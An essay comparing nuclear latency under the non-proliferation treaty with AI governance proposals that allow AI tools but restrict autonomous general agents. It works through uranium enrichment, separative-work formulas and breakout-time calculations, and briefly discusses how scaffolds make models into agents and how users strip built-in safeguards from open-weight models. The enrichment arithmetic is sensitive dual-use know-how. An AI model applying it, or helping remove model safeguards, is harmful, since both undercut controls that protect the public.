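# From permitted use to weapon: nuclear latency compared with turning AI tools into agents

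## Civilian nuclear technology, AI tools and the line each regime draws

Nuclear latency is the capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to build them. A country that enriches uranium for its power stations has some of this capacity whether or not it wants a bomb, and analysts often measure it by the time it would take to build one. This has been a problem for arms control since the 1960s, because the main treaty on nuclear weapons permits the civilian technology but forbids the weapon.

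Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence draw a line like the one between civilian nuclear technology and nuclear weapons. They would permit AI tools, which answer questions and give advice while people decide and act, but forbid AI that is highly capable, general and able to act on its own. However, a short program or a little extra training may be all that separates a permitted tool from a forbidden system.

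### Fuel for reactors and material for bombs

Reactors and bombs depend on the same chain reaction. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. A reactor holds this reaction at a steady rate, while in a bomb it grows uncontrolled in a tiny fraction of a second. Few materials can sustain the reaction, and uranium-235 is the only one that occurs in nature in any quantity. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself.

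Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapons programmes typically seek around 90%. The usual machine for both is the gas centrifuge, a tall cylinder that spins a gaseous uranium compound at very high speed. The spin pushes heavier molecules towards the wall, so the gas near the axis has a slightly higher share of uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them into a cascade, in which each stage feeds its richer gas to the next. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to 5% or to 90%, depending on how much separation the operator chooses to do.

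Plutonium is a second route to bomb material. Most of the uranium in reactor fuel is uranium-238, and some of it absorbs neutrons while the reactor runs and turns into plutonium, which can sustain a chain reaction. Spent fuel contains roughly 1% plutonium, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. Some countries do this to make fresh reactor fuel, but the separated plutonium can also be used in a bomb. Civilian nuclear programmes therefore differ greatly in how much they could help a weapons programme. A country with its own enrichment or reprocessing plant owns the equipment to make bomb material, whereas one that buys its fuel abroad and ships the spent fuel away has little beyond its reactors that a weapons programme could use.

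### The treaty's bargain

The legal line comes from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accepts inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In return it keeps an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. All parties, including the nuclear-weapon states, agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

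The treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment. It bans the finished device and puts the material under inspection, and states have argued ever since about how much it permits short of a weapon. John Carlson took up that argument in *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, soon after the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. He wrote that earlier challenges from states inside the treaty had come from secret programmes with little or no link to their inspected civilian ones. Iran, by contrast, had been forced to put a formerly secret programme under inspection, and it maintained that the treaty entitled any party to every part of the fuel cycle.

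Carlson called the resulting danger "safeguarded proliferation", in which a state builds up its capability under inspection, breaks no rule, and turns to weapons if and when it chooses. The limits in the Iran agreement ran for 15 years, and he warned that the same problem would return if Iran then expanded its enrichment as planned. Inspectors in such a country could account for all the nuclear material and still not know what its government would do next year. They could give other countries some warning, and how much would depend on how far the country still was from building a weapon.

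### How developers make and run a language model

The AI systems discussed here are mostly built around language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage for most models, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable, and repeats the process across a large share of all the good text people have written.

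Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, put the scale of the leading models of the time at 10^25 to 10^26 arithmetic operations. He estimated that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, doing that many would take around a billion years.

Predicting text well takes many skills, so the network comes out of pretraining with broad abilities. But it makes a poor assistant because it only continues whatever text it receives. Developers shape its behaviour through fine-tuning, a smaller round of further training that can use examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an attempt, people or an automatic grader score it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of a chatbot's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from these later stages.

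The finished model takes in text (and often images) and outputs text. It cannot search the web or send an email without a scaffold, an ordinary program around the model. If the model outputs a search request, the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. This loop can continue for as long as the scaffold allows. Scaffolds can also connect several copies of a model. In one of Aguirre's examples, the first copy proposes solutions to a mathematical problem, a second checks them, and a third writes up the answer.

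A developer's control also depends on who holds the weights. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send in text through an interface, so the developer can watch for misuse, filter requests or close an account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, put any scaffold around it and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A centrifuge hall lacks the properties that Aguirre says make software in general hard to control: software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders trivially and can be modified instantly.

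### Tool and agent

The best-known statement of the difference between a tool and an agent comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the institute, which worked on making a future superhuman AI safe. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed any such AI would be an agent.

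Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program considers many routes, scores each on distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The user may follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky simplified the contrast between a tool and an agent to two programs, each with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a human, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions scored well.

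Karnofsky took this as good news. If the first step is separate in the code, programmers can always attach the harmless second step, and he thought that most or all modern software allowed this. But the same separation also lets someone attach a step that acts on the output, as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had already argued to him. In emails published with the edited transcript of their call, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky described a program that only computes a prediction and prints it. Tallinn replied that such a system was inherently unstable, because someone only had to connect "a trivial 'master' program" that repeatedly queried it for the best next action and carried that action out.

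Karnofsky did not deny the danger, though he worried more about a person using the predictions to gain power. He answered that Google Maps would not drive anyone's car unless the car's owner connected the two, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Many reasonable people have since been tempted to make this kind of connection. In 2012 he allowed that some programmers might launch an agent to get ahead of their rivals, and thought security measures should be used to stop them. That shifts the burden of preventing harm from the software's design to whoever polices its use.

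*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on gwern.net, collects objections to the distinction between tools and agents. The line is not sharp even in Karnofsky's account, since he was willing to let a tool skip some steps of human review once experience had shown that they worked as intended. Here, a tool is a system that answers, predicts or advises while people decide and act, and an agent is one that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions itself. Real systems range between the two.

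### Aguirre's proposal

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, proposes a legal regime based on a version of this distinction. In his 2025 essay, he reads the letters of AGI, usually short for "artificial general intelligence", as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). He thinks the worst dangers arise when all three are high at once, a combination so far unique to humans, and wants to keep AI from reaching it at least until someone can show that such AI is controllable.

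A great deal stays legal. The table follows his own examples.

| Kind of system | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High in one property only | A bidding bot for auctions; a small language model; AlphaGo, the Go-playing program | Easiest to exempt from the strictest liability |
| Autonomous and general, but weak | A limited personal assistant | Ordinary liability, based on fault |
| Autonomous and capable, but narrow | A self-driving car | The regulation it already faces |
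| General and highly capable, but passive | An "oracle" that only answers questions | Ordinary liability, based on fault |
| High in all three | Full AGI | Strict liability, licensing, and no development without guarantees of safety and control |

Aguirre uses "tool" more broadly than Karnofsky does, including agents if they are narrow and controllable. In the fourth row, which matters most for the comparison with nuclear latency, the permitted system already has two of the three properties in full and lacks only autonomy.

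Liability does much of the early work in the scheme. Developers of systems in the last row would answer for harm whether or not anyone could prove fault, executives could face personal liability, and judges could order a halt. Aguirre hopes that companies would then leave such systems alone, and licensing would follow as regulators caught up. Behind this stand hard limits on computing power: at first 10^27 operations in total behind any model's output, and 10^20 operations per second while it runs. He gives 10^15 to 10^16 per second as roughly enough for a model to handle text at human speed, so the second limit leaves plenty of room. The limits are there to stop a runaway to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Aguirre concedes that unless they were quite low they would probably not prevent an AGI powerful enough to do serious damage, which leaves the rule about autonomy carrying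 much of the weight. (He also compares computing power with enriched uranium, as a scarce input that governments can count.)

For the systems that remain legal, he demands "meaningful and guaranteed human control". People must stay central to what the system does and keep the important decisions. If a system has some autonomy, its maker must guarantee limits on what it can do. As in other safety-critical fields, the guarantee must include a probability of failure and a justification for that figure. The most ambitious guarantee is a mathematical proof, for example that a human can always shut the program down. By his account, such proofs were feasible in 2025 for quite short programs and simple properties. He hoped that AI would extend them to scaffolds and eventually to AI systems themselves.

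The idea has since gathered support. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which has more than 900 individual signatories, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. It is less strict about agents, requiring independent review before development of highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable. A longer roadmap, *A Better Path*, followed in May 2026. It would use market incentives to favour controllable tools over autonomous agents, according to its launch notice, which Donline (2026) reposted in *The biggest AI companies are racing to replace humans*. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview with Aguirre about the roadmap, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, mention limits on access and "external guardrails".

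The word "external" points to a weakness that Aguirre admitted from the start. Once developers release a powerful system for general use and modification, he wrote in 2025, "any built-in safety measures are likely removable". *Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in Keep The Future Human, adds that people generally do remove them from open models. Aguirre would therefore not exempt open-weight models from safety rules. He thinks regulators should assume that users will remove every guardrail they can, and that even closed models will spread unless there is very high assurance of their security.

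He is about as frank on autonomy. In a table of abilities that AI still lacked at a human level, he notes under agency that wrappers (scaffolds) can make language models into agents. He gave a 90% chance that existing techniques, added to larger models, would supply the rest. In a footnote, he concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. As remedies, he suggests training models with a stunted ability to plan, or building pure oracles that avoid questions about what to do. If training instils such limits, they are in the weights, and anyone with an open-weight model can try to train them out.

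In both fields, the rule lets people legally possess something they could turn into what it forbids. How far is the permitted thing from the forbidden one, and does that distance determine whether the rule can work?

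## What nuclear latency means and what it predicts

The nuclear record is a rough guide to what latency predicts. *Hedging Our Bets*, by the political scientists Whitlark and Mehta (2019), defines a state as latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant. By that definition, 32 states have been latent at some time, including all ten that have obtained nuclear weapons. Another 17 had a weapons programme at some time but never obtained a bomb. The remaining five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) had only civilian programmes.

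Fewer than a third of latent states armed themselves, but 27 of the 32 had a weapons programme at some time. Neither fraction is the probability that a civilian enrichment plant will lead to a bomb, because some governments, beginning with that of the United States, built their first plants to make bombs. Whitlark and Mehta also found, in a statistical analysis, that alliances, lasting rivalries and economic capacity made a difference to which states became latent, whereas domestic energy needs generally did not.

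The fraction also depends on how much material a state must be able to make before it counts. In a talk on his book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) counted 33 countries with about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites, some of them only laboratories. According to Lodgaard's review of the book, thirteen of these countries got no further than making grams of material, ten could make enough for at least one bomb but stayed unarmed, and ten armed themselves. So half of the countries that could make enough for a bomb armed themselves, compared with ten of all 33.

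Even the civilian cases are not entirely civilian. Spain is one of Whitlark and Mehta's five, yet in 1973 its government showed Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, a study indicating that it could build a weapon quickly. Spain had no bomb programme, but Fuhrmann, writing in War on the Rocks, sees this as an attempt to use the possibility of one to get better terms from Washington.

### Latency, hedging and the threshold

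Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, use "latency" more narrowly than Whitlark and Mehta do. They mean capability that a state accumulates as a by-product of peaceful or other military work, with no plan to create a weapons option. In hedging, a government deliberately builds up the means to make a bomb but chooses to hold back for now. A threshold state has taken hedging about as far as it can go, and could have at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. Levite and Dalton place all three on a scale, with times they describe as rough estimates.

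| Status | What the state has done | Rough time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Acquired general technical capacity, with no weapons aim | More than two years |
| Hedging | Created a weapons option on purpose, one it can still reverse | More than six months |
| Threshold | Set up programmes for bomb material, basic weaponisation and delivery | Three to six months |
| Device nearly ready | Made the separate components of a device | Weeks |
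| Weapons almost ready | Made material cores and explosive packages, and kept them apart | Hours to days |

A state can stay at the nuclear threshold for years. Levite and Dalton write that India was there before it exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and probably remained there until it began to manufacture weapons in the late 1980s or early 1990s. A government may even prefer to stay at the threshold, since doing so can placate both supporters and opponents of the bomb at home and increase its bargaining power abroad.

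For that to work, other countries have to know, or at least suspect, how close the state is to a weapon. Fuhrmann describes a visit by American experts to North Korea in the early 2000s, before its first nuclear test. Their hosts showed them no weapon but handed one of them a glass jar of plutonium metal, and an official told the group they had now seen the country's deterrent.

Breakout is when a state abandons its commitments and races to build a weapon. Analysts call a secret attempt "sneak-out", which Levite and Dalton presume would take longer. Breakout time usually measures only how long the state would need to get enough material for one bomb. Levite and Dalton understand this focus, since bomb material is relatively easy to observe and quantify, but they think the figure can mislead. A usable arsenal also requires a working device, a means of delivery, forces trained to handle it,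 and a strategy for holding the option and then exercising it. The IAEA's mandate covers the material and the activities around it, but no international body has a mandate to check whether a state is acquiring the rest.

### Measuring the distance

Political scientists used to measure capability much more loosely. In 1984 Stephen Meyer listed ten technical and economic resources that a bomb programme would need, and used stand-ins for the ones he could not count. He assumed a state had enough explosives and electronics specialists if it manufactured cars, or if it assembled cars and also made radios and televisions. By his measure, 34 states were capable in 1982. Richard Stoll later updated the list, assuming that any state could buy uranium, and counted 48 for 1992.

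Sagan (2010) objected in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* that no state can build a bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, whatever else it can manufacture. Measures that neglected this had produced some odd rankings. In Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's 2007 dataset, Trinidad and Tobago scored higher for 2001 than North Korea, which had already separated plutonium and was five years from its first nuclear test. South Africa scored below full capability, although it had built six bombs in the 1980s and still held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

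Sagan thought such scores measure, at best, self-sufficiency, meaning whether a state could eventually build a bomb with no outside help. No state has ever done that. He defines latency as how quickly a state could build one from where it stands now. Confusing the two led scholars who saw dozens of capable states to conclude that the non-proliferation treaty had failed to hold the technology back.

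He also complained that engineers started from the fuel cycle but left out the politics. In 1977 a team led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter estimated that a state with access to bomb material needed about one year to make a weapon. A state that had a reactor, but whose only plutonium was still in its fuel, needed four years, and a state with no nuclear infrastructure needed at least six. In 2006 Robert Harney and colleagues broke a first uranium bomb programme into 196 tasks. They estimated that it would take about four years even for a state that already had a prototype enrichment plant. That is many times longer than the three to six months Levite and Dalton give for a state at the threshold, though their threshold state has also done much of the other work in advance.

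Both teams based their time estimates on American experience. A new programme might be slower because it was badly run, or faster because it skipped tests that American designers would insist on. It might also lack support from the country's leader, as in Egypt in the 1960s, when Gamal Abdel Nasser gave the nuclear weapons programme a low priority, partly because its head was an ally of his chief rival. Sagan concluded that any general measure of latency was likely to be "a chimera".

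A research group at Texas A&M University tried to build a better measure of latency. Sweeney (2014), in the doctoral dissertation *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, defined latency as the expected time for a state to develop a deliverable weapon, given its present position and its motivations. He estimated this time with a stochastic Petri net, a map of a project's tasks in which each task can start only when the ones it depends on are complete. The time each task takes varies at random within set limits. Running the simulation many times produces a spread of finishing dates, which gives an analyst both an average estimate and its uncertainty.

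Sweeney checked the tool against the American, Pakistani and South African programmes. The Pakistani check indicated that A. Q. Khan, the engineer who brought centrifuge technology to the country, changed its route to the bomb but may have had little effect on how long it took. These checks are somewhat reassuring, but the outcomes of all three programmes were already known. Because the tool assumes that the state has decided to build a weapon, it cannot predict whether a government will make that decision. It also assumes that analysts know the possible routes and can estimate how long each task takes. The tool is more useful for comparing policies, and NSSPI, the Texas A&M centre that ran the project, hoped it would show which acquisitions and decisions most affect the length of the path.

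### Japan, South Korea and Finland

These measures give different results for the same country. Japan has reprocessed plutonium since the 1970s and enriches uranium, so it is clearly latent by Whitlark and Mehta's test. Levite and Dalton think it could probably develop weapons "within a matter of months", yet they see little public evidence of active plans. Their scale has no obvious place for a state like this, which is near the threshold by the time it would need but merely latent by intention. Japan's intention is not entirely clear either. Fuhrmann quotes a former Japanese defence minister who credited the country's nuclear capability with "very great defensive deterrent functions".

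The time needed to build a weapon is also disputed. Sagan reports that outside observers often gave Japan six months to a year, while an internal government study after North Korea's 2006 test reportedly estimated three to five years. Much of the gap arises because the Japanese officials were assuming a warhead small enough to fit on a missile, along with a new reactor and a larger reprocessing plant. A single crude device would take less time. Commentators who call Japan a screwdriver's turn from the bomb are exaggerating, as Fuhrmann says. Levite and Dalton reserve that phrase for states that have already made the parts.

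South Korea operates many power reactors but has no commercial enrichment or reprocessing plant. It pursued a bomb in the 1970s and gave up. Many of its politicians now call for "nuclear latency", by which they explicitly mean the ability to develop weapons. Levite and Dalton would call this hedging. Sweeney used his tool to examine how acquiring fuel-cycle plants would affect the country's path to a weapon. Either of two ways of reprocessing spent fuel would shorten it, and commercial enrichment would shorten it most, even if Seoul built the enrichment plant only to fuel its reactors.

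Finland has power reactors too, but it neither enriches nor reprocesses, and it has never pursued a weapon. By Whitlark and Mehta's test, it is not latent. Wohlstetter's 1977 timetable put a state in its position about four years from a bomb. In June 2026, Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from the nuclear energy law. Levite and Dalton mention this among signs of renewed interest in weapons options. But lifting the ban does not mean Finland plans to build a weapon, and it brought the country no closer to having the material for one.

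### Do civilian programmes lead to weapons?

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, examined whether countries with power reactors are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether it had a power reactor and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons the following year. The annual chance of beginning was 0.17% for countries with a working reactor and 0.25% for the rest. When he also counted reactors under construction, the chance was 0.51% for countries with a reactor and 0.20% for the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the percentages rest on very few events. Only one country, Argentina, accounts for the 0.17%, and four account for the 0.51%.

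Wealthy industrial countries are more likely to have reactors and are also better able to build bombs, which could distort the comparison. Miller therefore ran nine regression models, six of which adjusted for differences in wealth, industry or politics. In seven of the nine, an energy programme was associated with lower odds of pursuing weapons, and in none was the effect clearly different from zero. In one model that adjusted for wealth and industry, countries with reactors built or under construction had 40% higher odds of pursuit, but industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller concedes that the tests have limited power because countries so rarely pursue weapons. The results are evidence against a large effect of nuclear energy, but the tests could easily miss a modest one.

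States that pursued weapons were not clearly more successful if they had a nuclear energy programme. Of the 17 weapons programmes Miller examined from 1954 onwards, four of the nine in states with nuclear energy produced a bomb, against three of the eight in states without it. He counts North Korea among the states without nuclear energy because it never had a working power programme. Moving it to the other group changes the success rates to 50% with nuclear energy and about 29% without, which is much closer to the conventional view.

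His explanation is that reactors make a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. They give foreign intelligence agencies something to watch. When a state seeking weapons had reactors built or under construction, American analysts underestimated its progress in about 15% of their assessments, compared with 52% when it had none. They also overestimated progress much more often when the state had reactors. The United States imposed sanctions on these states more than three times as often as on weapons-seeking states without reactors. Sanctions can badly hurt an energy programme, because most countries with reactors depend on foreign suppliers for equipment and fuel.

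That last restraint is weaker for a country that enriches its own uranium, the kind Whitlark and Mehta call latent. Miller measured power reactors, and many of the states in his data could not make bomb material. Earlier researchers who looked at capabilities closer to making a bomb found a stronger connection to weapons programmes. Matthew Kroenig, for example, linked these programmes to foreign transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. Fuhrmann had earlier found a link with civilian nuclear cooperation agreements, and Jo and Gartzke found one with their measure of latent capacity, though Sagan's criticism leaves that result in doubt.

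Miller replies that he was asking a narrower question. More than twenty of the countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. He also considers it nearly a tautology that nuclear know-how in general correlates with weapons programmes, since nobody can build a bomb without some. The findings are compatible if reactors add little to the risk and enrichment or reprocessing plants add more. But states that want bombs also seek enrichment, so even a strong correlation would not show that having such plants made them want bombs.

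### Capability or intention

More states may soon have such plants, because new small modular reactors often need fuel enriched to between 5% and 20% and a US ban on Russian enriched uranium takes effect in 2028. Alvin Chew, a researcher in Singapore, describes these pressures in RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026) but is fairly relaxed about the result. He notes that Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all enrich uranium and have no intention of making weapons. He would focus on discouraging states from wanting weapons, and would add intelligence and political analysis to the inspectors' technical data. If he is right, enrichment can spread without a matching spread of bombs, and the first warning signs will appear in a country's politics.

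Carlson sees national enrichment and reprocessing as the underlying problem because they make "safeguarded proliferation" possible. He also expects that if states come to believe their neighbours' civilian programmes are weapons options, they will lose confidence in the treaty and in inspection, even before any state breaks out.

Two of Chew's own examples, Argentina and Brazil, partly support Carlson. Miller's data lists both as states that once pursued nuclear weapons, although scholars dispute whether Argentina ever wanted them. Their governments changed course, but both countries still enrich uranium. So intentions can change for the better, as Chew hopes, but a later government could change them back and would already have the enrichment plants. Outsiders might not see this coming because, as Sagan notes, some governments are themselves undecided or divided about the bomb.

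Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, accepts part of each argument. He worries little about Germany's share in an enrichment company and a great deal about Iran's programme, so intention matters to him. But he denies that the treaty gives every country a right to enrich, and he wants to deter the most worrying states from getting close to a weapon as well as from building one. Levite and Dalton think a ban on threshold status is politically, legally and technically infeasible. They would instead require states approaching that status to accept more transparency and show that they do not intend to go further.

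Iran is a hard test of these views. It enriched uranium to 60%, which no other state without nuclear weapons was doing, and Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and again in 2026. Fuhrmann's statistics on rival states from 1946 to 2010 suggest why the same kinds of plants served other countries better. After a state acquired enrichment or reprocessing and showed restraint, its rival's foreign policy, measured by United Nations votes, moved 8% to 12% closer to its own. If the state was racing for a bomb, the two moved 10% to 32% further apart, and the risk of preventive attack rose. Whether Iran was racing is disputed, but its rivals acted as though it might be. It has not yet obtained a weapon. Levite and Dalton think its leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping short of one left them open to attack. If they did, the strikes may have made them more intent on building one.

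## Bomb material as the slow step, and how breakout time is calculated

Breakout time, as governments usually quote it, ends when a country has enough material for one bomb. This endpoint makes sense because making the material, rather than designing the bomb, has usually been the slow step, taking most of the time and resources. Accounts of the first bomb programme show this.

### What the Manhattan Project paid for

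By the end of 1945 the United States had spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks this spending down by site.

| Site or item | Main purpose | Cost in millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | Raw uranium, graphite and other supplies | 103 | 5% |
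| Los Alamos | Designing the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | Work outside the main sites | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | Administration | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | A backup material for reactors | 27 | 1% |

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) concludes that some 80% of the money went on plants for making bomb material. Wellerstein, a historian, thinks the project was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of science. Nearly three-quarters of the spending was on plant rather than operations, so most of it bought a system that could keep making material after the first bombs. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein explains Germany's failure the same way. Its physicists'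 understanding was not very far behind, but the country never came close to industrial production.

The 80% probably overstates the share a later programme would have to spend on material. The Americans did not know which method would work, so they built three kinds of enrichment plant at Oak Ridge and plutonium reactors at Hanford at the same time. A country that starts today can choose one route. Even so, a quarter of the combined cost of Oak Ridge and Hanford would have been about five times the cost of Los Alamos.

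### A bomb design from the library

The cost of Los Alamos is only indirect evidence of how hard its knowledge was to reproduce, because a cheap project could still have produced a secret that no other country could work out for itself. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, set out to test whether another country could work it out. It called the test the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country would be next to get the bomb.

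Livermore asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. A third joined later, and one of the original pair left. The surviving records, published with a commentary by the National Security Archive (2025), show that the physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, in case an expert's reaction gave something away. By the spring of 1967 they had a design, apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. After their final briefing at Livermore, a veteran designer told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

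The report also estimated the imaginary country's costs. The "major expense" was producing plutonium. The reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and around $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Designing the bomb had taken about three person-years.

Nobody built the bomb, so we have only experts' judgement that it would have worked. Two of those experts wrote a critique that is still heavily censored, and the Nuclear Museum lists it among the reasons to doubt the physicists' confidence. Livermore itself estimated that the three physicists were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and they had the use of its computers. James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the report, warned that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, because much of the skill in making weapons comes from practice. The experiment is therefore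 good evidence that secrecy about design will not stop a competent state, but much weaker evidence that such a state would find the weapon easy to manufacture.

Three years is longer than most estimates of breakout time. But a government can have a few physicists do the design work early, in ordinary offices, while engineers build the enrichment plant. Design then adds little or nothing to the total time, and outsiders have little to see.

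### Separative work

The effort of enriching uranium can be calculated quite precisely. An enrichment plant splits a stream of uranium into an enriched product and a depleted waste, which engineers call tails. Let F, P and W be the kilograms of uranium in the feed, the product and the waste, and let f, p and w be the fraction of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears, so two equations must hold:

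F = P + W

F × f = P × p + W × w

Together they give the amount of feed for each kilogram of product:

F / P = (p − w) / (f − w)

This is only a matter of bookkeeping, and effort needs another measure. Engineers assign each kilogram of uranium a "value" that depends on its fraction x of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The value is zero for an even mixture of the two forms of uranium and rises as either one comes to dominate, so it tracks how well sorted the material is. Separative work, S, is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what went in:

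S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

Engineers measure separative work (S) in kilograms and call each one a separative work unit (SWU). MIT's course note *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains that S is useful because, in an ideal cascade, it is proportional to the total flow of material through the machines, and therefore to the energy and equipment required.

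The IAEA's "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, the approximate amount at which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out, contains 25 kg of uranium-235. At 90% enrichment, this means 27.8 kg of uranium. If the plant starts with natural uranium, at 0.711%, and leaves 0.4% in the waste, each kilogram of product needs about 288 kg of feed. The three values are 1.758 for the product, 5.473 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The formula gives about 170.4 SWU per kilogram of product, or roughly 4,730 SWU for all 27.8 kg.

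In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015), Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA inspector, used a round figure of 5,000 SWU. The exact total depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste. A plant that leaves only 0.3% needs less natural uranium but about 5,360 SWU.

If the waste stays at 0.4% throughout, the total work is the same whether the plant enriches straight to 90% or stops on the way. That makes it easy to calculate how much of the work a country has done when it holds enough uranium at some lower level.

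| Starting enrichment | Uranium needed for one bomb's worth | SWU still to do | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 8,000 kg | 4,730 | 0% |
| 5% | 541 kg | 1,420 | 70% |
| 20% | 127 kg | 486 | 90% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 122 | 97% |

So a country with enough ordinary reactor fuel has done 70% of the work, even though 5% looks far from 90%. The percentages measure uranium-235 as a share of the mixture, but the machines have to remove the uranium-238. Natural uranium contains about 140 kg of uranium-238 for every kilogram of uranium-235. That falls to 19 kg at 5%, 4 kg at 20%, and two-thirds of a kilogram at 60%. The plant in this example removes almost 7,500 kg to get from natural uranium to 5%, but only 14 kg to get from 60% to 90%.

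Most of the enrichment work therefore falls in the range that civilian programmes use, much as pretraining takes most of the computing for a language model before fine-tuning begins. A country that made fuel for some new small reactors, which is enriched to up to 20%, would have done as much as 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* makes a similar comparison for research reactors, where going from 20% to weapons grade takes little extra effort compared with reaching 20%.

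### From work to time

Dividing the work that remains by the rate at which the centrifuges can do it gives the breakout time:

breakout time = SWU still to do / SWU per year

The capacity in the denominator is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the rating of each. Heinonen rated Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. Iran had about 9,000 of them running in March 2015. At 1 SWU a year each, they would have needed six to seven months to turn natural uranium into enough enriched uranium for one bomb.

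In 2021, Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, an American think tank, calculated a shorter breakout time using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. He assumed a plant with a capacity of 6,000 SWU a year and a supply of uranium already enriched to 19.75%. Each kilogram of 90% uranium then takes only 17.70 SWU, so the plant could make about 338 kg in a year. That contains 305 kg of uranium-235, or 12 significant quantities, so Henderson put the breakout time at one month. The formula gives the same result more directly, since dividing the 492 SWU needed for one bomb by 6,000 gives 0.082 of a year, or 30 days.

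The breakout time in this example depends mostly on the supply of 19.75% uranium, the enrichment level Henderson described as Iran's new target. One bomb requires almost 130 kg of it. A country that had the centrifuges but not this stock would first have to do the other nine-tenths of the enrichment work.

| Starting material | 3,000 SWU a year | 6,000 SWU a year | 12,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
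| Natural uranium | 19 months | 9.5 months | 4.7 months |
| 3.67% | 7 months | 3.5 months | 1.8 months |
| 19.75% | 60 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| 60% | 15 days | 7 days | 4 days |

Doubling the number of centrifuges halves the breakout time, whatever the starting material. Starting with 60% enriched uranium instead of natural uranium divides the time by almost 39. A country starting with natural uranium would need almost 39 times as many centrifuges to match that. The enrichment of the stock therefore affects breakout time more than any other input, provided the country has enough enriched material.

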